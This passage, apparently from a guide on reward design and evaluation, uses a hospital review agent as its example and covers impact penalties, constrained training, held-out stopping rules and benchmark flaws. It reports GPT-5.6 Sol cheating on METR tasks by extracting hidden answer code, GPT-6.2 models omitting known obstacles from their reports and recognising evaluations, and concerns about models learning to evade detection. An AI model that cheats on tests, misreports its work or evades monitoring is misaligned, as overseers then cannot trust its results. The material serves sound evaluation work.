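| The world as it was at the start | The agent takes sushi off a conveyor belt to stop a diner from eating it |
| The world if the agent had never acted | The agent rescues a vase from the belt, collects its reward, and puts the vase back to be broken |
| The world if the agent had skipped only its latest action | The charge misses delayed harm unless the designer also simulates what happens next |

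Turner, Hadfield-Menell and Tadepalli (2019), in *Conservative Agency*, introduced the last of these baselines along with a related charge called attainable utility preservation. The designer picks some auxiliary goals, which can be random. Q_i(s, a) is the total reward that the agent could still earn on goal i after taking action a in state s, and ∅ means doing nothing. The agent's reward is

R(s, a) − λ × [sum of |Q_i(s, a) − Q_i(s, ∅)|] / [sum of Q_i(s, ∅)]

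An action that greatly changes how well the agent could achieve many goals probably also affects the goal the designer intended. In small grid worlds, as few as five random goals were enough to prevent a side effect.

The formula penalizes gains as well as losses, because an agent that disables its off-switch gains the ability to pursue every goal for longer. Krakovna and colleagues note that penalizing gains can also discourage useful changes. In the experiments by Turner and colleagues, a λ above 1 stopped the agent from finishing the task, since finishing ended its chance to pursue anything else. Their simplest version also failed the off-switch test, because it compared the agent's options only one step ahead.

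Even doing nothing can be a poor baseline. In an example from Krakovna and colleagues, a driver who does nothing on a winding road will crash, so a self-driving car measured against that crash would not be penalized for spilling coffee on its passengers.

The larger obstacle is scale, because exact relative reachability compares every pair of states. This is impractical beyond a grid world, and nobody can list the states of the internet. *AI Agents Should be Regulated* (2025) also points out that such measures need states that the designer can observe. According to *Small agents should know what their tools do* (2026), work on language-model agents has mostly tested for harmful actions at evaluation time, while other systems block actions from outside the model, such as by giving each tool call only the access it needs.

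### When a limit is better than a price

Constrained reinforcement learning connects the two approaches. The developer trains the system to maximize average reward while keeping average cost within a limit. A common training method subtracts a penalty for each unit of cost, raising the penalty while average cost is over the limit and lowering it while average cost is under.

Suppose the pharmacists can spend an average of 60 minutes on each draft. The best mixture is then half A and half B, with an average score of 0.78. The charge that supports this mixture is 0.00067 per minute, because both drafts then have the same score once the charge is subtracted. The hospital chooses the number of minutes and training finds the charge, which helps when the hospital knows how many hours its pharmacists have but not what a point of quality is worth.

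A limit on the average still allows single drafts that take 90 minutes. A limit of 60 minutes on every draft rules those out, but it also ranks a draft that scores 0.77 after 59 minutes above draft B, which scores 0.76 after 30. A penalty for each minute fits better if every minute matters about as much as the last, while a limit fits better if the committee meets in an hour and an unchecked draft is useless.

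Charging an AI system for harm works badly when the harm is rare and severe. Suppose one attempt in 10,000 overwrites part of the patient database, and the hospital charges 1,000 points for it. The average charge of 0.1 points per attempt may be exactly right, but if training compares attempts in groups of eight, only about one group in 1,250 contains an example to learn from. In that group, subtracting the mean reward and dividing by the standard deviation gives the harmful attempt about −2.65, whether the charge is 1,000 points or 100. The other seven get about +0.38 each, almost regardless of how good they are. Withholding write access to the database prevents the damage from the first attempt onward, whatever the agent learns.

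Adjusting the penalty automatically does not solve the problem. *Calibrating Conservatism for Scalable Oversight* (Overman and Bayati, 2026) describes a system that becomes more cautious after each harm and less cautious after safe actions until the harm rate meets a target. The system has to observe each harm to adjust its caution, and a target rate gives little protection if a single harm would be a disaster.

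A weakness of limits is that someone must know what to forbid. Turner and colleagues looked for a general charge because they did not think designers could specify every relevant constraint. Broad limits need no long list, but they also block harmless actions. *The Helpful Agent Problem* (Choudhury, Sarker and Zilberstein, 2026) makes this point about confining each agent to the files its own task requires, which would prevent safe favours between agents as well as harmful ones. The hospital can soften such a rule by letting the agent ask a person for wider access.

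If nobody can measure a harm, the hospital cannot penalize the agent for it or limit it directly. It can only restrict an action that might lead to the harm, or assign the burden to someone who will notice it later. For example, nobody knows when the agent delivers a review how hard it will be to update in two years, but a program can check that every figure has a source and a page number. The hospital can also let the librarian who will update the review send it back if she could not maintain it.

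## Testing and revising the scope

The hospital now has a rubric, a set of limits and a charge for its pharmacists' time, but it does not know how the agent will respond to them. It can test the design before training, when fixing a mistake only requires redrafting the rubric, then at intervals during training, and again afterward. All the hospital's figures in this section are invented.

### Before training

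The hospital should first find out which outcomes the score undervalues. Wang and Huang's distortion index compares a quality's weight in the signal with its true importance. If the reward comes from a neural network, they suggest obtaining the weight by automatic differentiation, which calculates how much the reward changes when the quality changes slightly. Experts or users can supply the true importance.

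If the hospital uses a rubric, it can add one fault at a time to a sound review and see how many points the judge deducts. It can't rely on the points printed in the rubric alone, because the judge may miss a fault. The committee decides how many points the judge should deduct for each fault.

| Fault added to a sound review | Points lost | Points it should lose | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| A relevant trial is missing | 8 | 4 | 2.0 |
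| Page references are missing | 3 | 3 | 1.0 |
| A bleeding rate is wrong | 7 | 10 | 0.7 |
| Three pages of padding | 1 | 3 | 0.33 |
| The review trusts a badly biased trial | 2 | 10 | 0.2 |

The hospital should expect the agent to put its effort into finding trials and neglect assessing them. Wang and Huang warn that such a ranking can be wrong when some qualities take much more effort to improve than others. Here the difference probably adds to the neglect, since adding a trial to a review is quicker than assessing it.

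The hospital should also look for easy ways to raise the score. It could have the untrained agent write 100 reviews of the same question and ask a pharmacist to read the five with the highest scores. Another language model could try to improve a finished review's score without opening any more studies. If that model gains 9 points by adding a table of trial names with no discussion, the hospital can change the criterion so that a trial counts only if the review gives its result and main weakness.

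These searches find only the tricks that an untrained agent or a tester can think of, and training may produce others.

### During training

Before training starts, the hospital chooses a held-out signal, decides how often to check it, and writes down the conditions for stopping. Otherwise, people who have spent weeks on a run and can see the reward rising may find reasons to continue.

The held-out signal here is the number of correct answers to 200 stand-in questions that large trials have since settled. Every 100 steps, pharmacists also read 40 pairs of reviews without the rubric. Each pair has one review from the current agent and one from the starting agent, in random order.

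| Training step | Average reward | Held-out questions right, of 200 | Pairs in which pharmacists prefer the current agent, of 40 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.52 | 116 | – |
| 100 | 0.61 | 128 | 24 |
| 200 | 0.68 | 138 | 28 |
| 300 | 0.73 | 134 | 25 |
| 400 | 0.77 | 124 | 17 |

The hospital has decided to stop if the reward is still rising, the held-out result is more than two standard errors below its best, and pharmacists prefer the current agent in fewer than half the pairs.

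At step 300, the agent gets 13 questions wrong that it got right at step 200, and 9 right that it got wrong. If its ability had not changed, the 22 switches would split about evenly, and the difference between losses and gains would have a standard error of √22, or about 4.7. The net loss of 4 questions could easily be chance, so training continues. At step 400, the agent has lost 22 questions and gained 8 since step 200. The net loss of 14 is about 2.6 standard errors, and pharmacists prefer the current agent in only 17 pairs. The hospital stops training and goes back to the version from step 200.

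With 50 questions instead of 200, the same rate of decline would have been only about 1.3 standard errors, so training would have continued. A hospital that watched only the reward would have kept the version from step 400, whose conclusions are hardly better than the starting agent's.

By step 400, the sampled reviews mention more trials but call nearly all of them reliable, which may explain why quality fell. The test before training had predicted this pattern. The hospital can now lower the points for coverage and require an explanation for each judgement of reliability.

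The version from step 200 was the best of several, so its 138 correct answers probably include some luck. The hospital tests it on another 200 questions that nobody has used, and it gets 132 right, which is the fairer estimate of how good the agent is.

### After training

Both the rubric and the held-out questions cover only outcomes that someone thought of. To look for others, the hospital can compare the starting and finished agents on unrelated tasks and read complete records of their work without a checklist. It can also ask the librarian, the IT staff and the pharmacists on the wards what has changed for them.

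Tasks in which something goes wrong are especially useful tests. OpenAI's system card for its GPT-6.2 models, quoted in Zvi Mowshowitz's newsletter post *GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol*, reports that the models did about as well as GPT-6 Astra on most alignment evaluations but were more likely to leave out known obstacles when describing their work.

The hospital could test for this by blocking one of four databases in 40 practice tasks. Suppose the starting agent mentions the blocked database in 35 reviews and the trained agent in 19. No criterion covered blocked databases, and a review that appears complete may score higher for coverage. The hospital can then use a program to compare each review with the log and reject any that doesn't report a failed search.

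GPT-6.2 Astra also showed more signs than its predecessor of recognising when it was being evaluated, so the hospital should mix such tests with real work, as it does with random audits.

### One set of runs, three results

Evaluators' choice of what counts as success can change a result more than a new model does. For example, *Summary of METR's predeployment evaluation of GPT-5.6 Sol* (METR, 2026) gives three very different results for the same model.

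METR was measuring the model's time horizon, a metric it introduced in *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Software Tasks* (2025). METR times people with relevant expertise as they complete a set of tasks, mostly in software. The 50 percent time horizon is the length of task, in human working time, that the model is expected to complete with 50 percent probability. The metric does not measure how long the model itself works.

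Epoch AI's *METR Time Horizons* explains that each model attempts each task about eight times, and METR then fits a logistic curve to the results. One way to write the curve is

P = 1 / (1 + (t/h)^b)

where P is the chance of success on a task that takes a person t hours, h is the time horizon, and b is how steeply success falls as tasks get longer. If h is 2 hours and b is 1, the model should succeed on 67 percent of one-hour tasks, 50 percent of two-hour tasks and 20 percent of eight-hour tasks.

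GPT-5.6 Sol cheated more often than any other public model METR had tested with the same software. METR counts a model as cheating when it exploits a bug in the test environment or uses a strategy the task forbids. In one task, the model extracted hidden source code that described the expected answer. In another, its intermediate submissions contained hidden code that revealed information about the tests.

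| How METR treats a run with cheating | What the number then measures | Time horizon | 95 percent interval |
|---|---|---|---|
| As a failure, its usual rule | Success within the rules | 11.3 hours | 5 to 40 hours |
| Drops it | Success in the runs without detected cheating | 71 hours | 13 to 11,400 hours |
| As a success | A passing score by any means | Over 270 hours | Not given |

The estimated horizon depends on how cheating is counted. Suppose a model makes ten attempts at 16-hour tasks, with four honest successes, three honest failures and three runs in which it cheats. Its success rate is 40 percent if cheating counts as failure, 57 percent if those runs are excluded, and 70 percent if cheating counts as success. With b set to 1, curves through these rates give horizons of about 11, 21 and 37 hours. A flatter curve would spread them further apart.

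METR does not consider any of its three estimates robust. The lowest depends on METR detecting the cheating, and may be too low if the model could have honestly solved some of the tasks it cheated on. Dropping the cheating runs left no data for several of the long tasks that are most informative about a capable model, which is why the upper limit of that estimate's interval is more than five years of full-time work. The highest estimate is well beyond the range that METR's tasks can measure reliably. Cheating rates also depend on the prompt and the exact wording of the task, so new instructions could change a model's measured horizon without changing its abilities.

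After a revision in January 2026, only 31 of METR's 228 tasks took people eight hours or more, according to its *Time Horizon 1.1*. In *Why it's getting harder to measure AI performance* (2026), Lee explains that to estimate a model's ability, METR needs some tasks that the model can do and some that it cannot. Claude Opus 4.6 solved some of the hardest tasks, and the interval for its estimated time horizon ran from 5 to 66 hours.

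METR concluded from OpenAI's results on other benchmarks, and from the long-term trend, that GPT-5.6 Sol was not far beyond the best existing systems at software and research. OpenAI's legal and communications staff had to approve METR's post, but METR says their review did not change its conclusions.

Measured time horizons also depend on the choice of tasks. In a January 2026 note on the limits of the measure, METR reports time horizons 40 to 100 times shorter for tasks in which a model operates a computer by looking at the screen. In November 2026, Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues published an update, *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly and are getting harder to measure*. It added much longer tasks and more open-ended ones, according to Newsroom America's (2026) summary of a report by *MIT Technology Review*. When models had to design new evaluations, METR's staff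 judged none of the results useful.

The hospital should decide how to score cheating before it sees any results, and the right rule depends on the purpose of the test. A review based on a stolen password should count as a failure if the committee wants to know whether it can rely on the agent's reviews, but as a success if the security staff want to know what the agent could do with a stolen password.

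### Tests that reject correct work

A score can also be too strict. SWE-bench Verified is a set of 500 programming problems taken from real repairs to public software. The model receives a description of the fault and the code from before the repair, then writes a change. The change counts as correct if it passes hidden tests from the original repair.

OpenAI created SWE-bench Verified in 2024, after three software engineers had reviewed each of 1,699 candidate problems. *Why SWE-bench Verified no longer measures frontier coding capabilities* (2026) describes a second check, in which at least six engineers reviewed each of 138 problems that OpenAI's o3 model had not solved consistently in 64 attempts. It reports that at least 82 of these problems (59.4 percent) had flawed tests that rejected correct solutions.

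In 49 problems, the tests required a particular way of writing the code. In one, the task was to make a diagram tool read the type labels that programmers add to their code. The tests loaded a function called get_annotation, which the description never mentioned, and many correct solutions failed immediately because they used other names. In 26 problems, the tests checked for something that the description left out. In one of these, the original repair fixed three faults in a mathematical function, but the description mentioned only one. Models fixed that fault and failed the tests for the other two. The remaining seven problems had other flaws.

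OpenAI chose the 138 problems because a strong model struggled with them, so the 59.4 percent flaw rate can't be applied to the whole set. But the 82 flawed problems are 16.4 percent of all 500. A model that solved every other problem and none of these would score 83.6 percent, and the best reported score was already 80.9 percent.

Models could pass some flawed problems by remembering the original fix. GPT-5.2 solved 31 problems that OpenAI had considered almost impossible. In one, the tests required a setting that the description did not call for, and GPT-5.2 recalled in its chain of thought when the real software had introduced that setting. OpenAI then had another model question GPT-5.2, Claude Opus 4.5 and Gemini 3 Flash about the problems. For some problems, each of the three reproduced the original fix or exact details of the problem text. A rising score could therefore mean that a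 model had seen more of the answers.

The hospital would make a similar mistake if its rubric required a section headed "Risk of bias". A review that explained the bias in each trial under another heading would lose the points, and the agent would learn in training to write the heading. Pharmacists who audit only high-scoring reviews won't find this error, so they should also read a sample of those that failed.

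### Updating the proxy during optimisation

In Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell's model, a fixed proxy eventually does harm because the optimiser keeps making trades that are no longer worthwhile. Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell also study what happens when a person can replace the proxy at regular intervals. They define the sensitivity of an attribute as

(∂U/∂s) / (∂C/∂s)

where s is the amount of the attribute, U is utility and C measures the use of limited resources. Sensitivity is therefore how much people gain from a little more of the attribute, relative to the resources it takes. At each interval, the person observes the world, builds a proxy from the attributes with the highest sensitivities, and gives it to the optimiser or switches the optimiser off.

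In the earlier example of a content recommender, utility is the sum of four attributes, and the sum of their squares cannot exceed 100. The sensitivity of each attribute is then 1/(2s), where s is its level, so people gain most from increasing whichever attribute is scarcest. The proxy can include two attributes.

| Revenue and engagement quality | Diversity and well-being | Sensitivity of each pair | Utility | Best decision |
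|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1, 1 | 7, 7 | 0.50 and 0.07 | 16 | Reward revenue and engagement quality |
| 3, 3 | 6.4, 6.4 | 0.17 and 0.08 | 18.8 | Continue |
| 5, 5 | 5, 5 | 0.10 and 0.10 | 20 | Switch off |
| 7, 7 | 1, 1 | 0.07 and 0.50 | 16 | Reward diversity and well-being instead |

Updating helps because the optimiser takes resources only from attributes that are worth less than the ones it is improving. As the rewarded attributes grow, this difference in worth shrinks. When all the sensitivities are equal, no further trade helps, and the person should stop.

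The guarantee requires diminishing returns and an optimiser that wastes nothing, changes the world slowly enough for the person to react, and does not interfere with the updates. In the table, a person who did not look until the last row would find all the gains gone. The model allows the optimiser to restore diversity afterwards, but a hospital cannot undo a death from bleeding.

Even when these assumptions hold, the method may stop before reaching the best result. If the proxy could include only one attribute, the guarantee would fail at the start, because revenue and engagement quality have equal sensitivities and the optimiser might sacrifice one for the other. Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell show that a proxy made from the most and least sensitive attributes leads to the best result if the optimiser leaves all the other attributes unchanged. In the example, revenue and diversity could both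 move to 5, followed by engagement quality and well-being.

The method requires the person to know the current level of every attribute and what a little more of each would be worth. When the outcome cannot be audited, the result therefore assumes information that the designer lacks.

The hospital can still use a rough version for qualities its pharmacists can judge. At each check, they could say which quality would be most useful to improve with another hour's work. Early in training, they might choose coverage. Once the agent finds 95 percent of the trials, they will probably choose how well it weighs them, and the hospital can move points from coverage to weighing. This method gives no guidance on patients' health in five years.

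### The costs of revision

A held-out signal becomes less independent each time the hospital acts on it. If the hospital adds the signal to the reward, the agent can learn to raise it like any other score. Using the signal to choose among versions of the agent has a similar but weaker effect. With 200 questions and about 65 percent correct, the standard error is 3.4 percentage points. If ten versions are equally good and their sampling errors are independent, the highest-scoring one will appear, on average, about 5 points better than it really is.

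Rewriting the rubric after studying the agent's mistakes on the held-out questions also fits it to those questions. The hospital can move used questions into training and write new ones, but suitable questions are scarce. A public test can end up in training data without anyone deciding to put it there, as SWE-bench Verified shows.

Monitoring has the same weakness. METR was reassured that GPT-5.6 Sol's cheating was easy to see, and partly credited OpenAI for not training against the model's chain of thought. METR added that it could become more worried if later models showed much less bad behaviour, because repeated rounds of training might have taught them to evade detection.

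A revision can also leave the cause of a problem in place. After giving up SWE-bench Verified, OpenAI recommended SWE-Bench Pro. The best models' scores on its public problems rose from 23.3 to 80.3 percent in eight months. In *Separating signal from noise in coding evaluations*, OpenAI reports that it later audited those problems too and estimated that about 30 percent were broken. An automated review with human supervision found faults in 27.4 percent of the problems, and human engineers found them in 34.1 percent. As in SWE-bench Verified, some tests were too strict. Others were lax enough to pass incomplete repairs.

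OpenAI withdrew its recommendation. The new set had fewer signs of leaked answers, but its problems also came from changes that programmers had made for one another, and the tests were written to check one particular change. OpenAI now hopes experienced developers will write problems specifically for testing models.

Wang and Huang describe a similar pattern in reward design, where developers fix one form of gaming and another appears on a quality that nobody monitors. To see why in their model, suppose four qualities are equally important, each improves with the square root of effort, and half of the agent's behaviour follows the signal (λ is 0.5). Each quality the signal covers has its true weight.

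| Design | Effort on each covered quality | Effort on each omitted quality | Total quality, where the best possible is 2.00 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Two qualities omitted | 40% | 10% | 1.90 |
| One of them added to the signal | 31% | 8% | 1.94 |
| Two omitted, but λ reduced to 0.25 | 32% | 18% | 1.98 |

Adding a quality to the signal improves the total but takes effort away from the quality that is still missing. If the missing quality is the warning about a dangerous dose, the hospital may lose more than it gains. After each revision, the hospital should therefore repeat the whole test of damaged reviews, including the faults it did not try to fix.

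In this example, weakening the incentive works better than adding a criterion. But this result depends on the model's assumption that any behaviour the signal does not control already follows the hospital's priorities. If the agent weighs evidence badly before training, it will still do so after training with a weaker signal.
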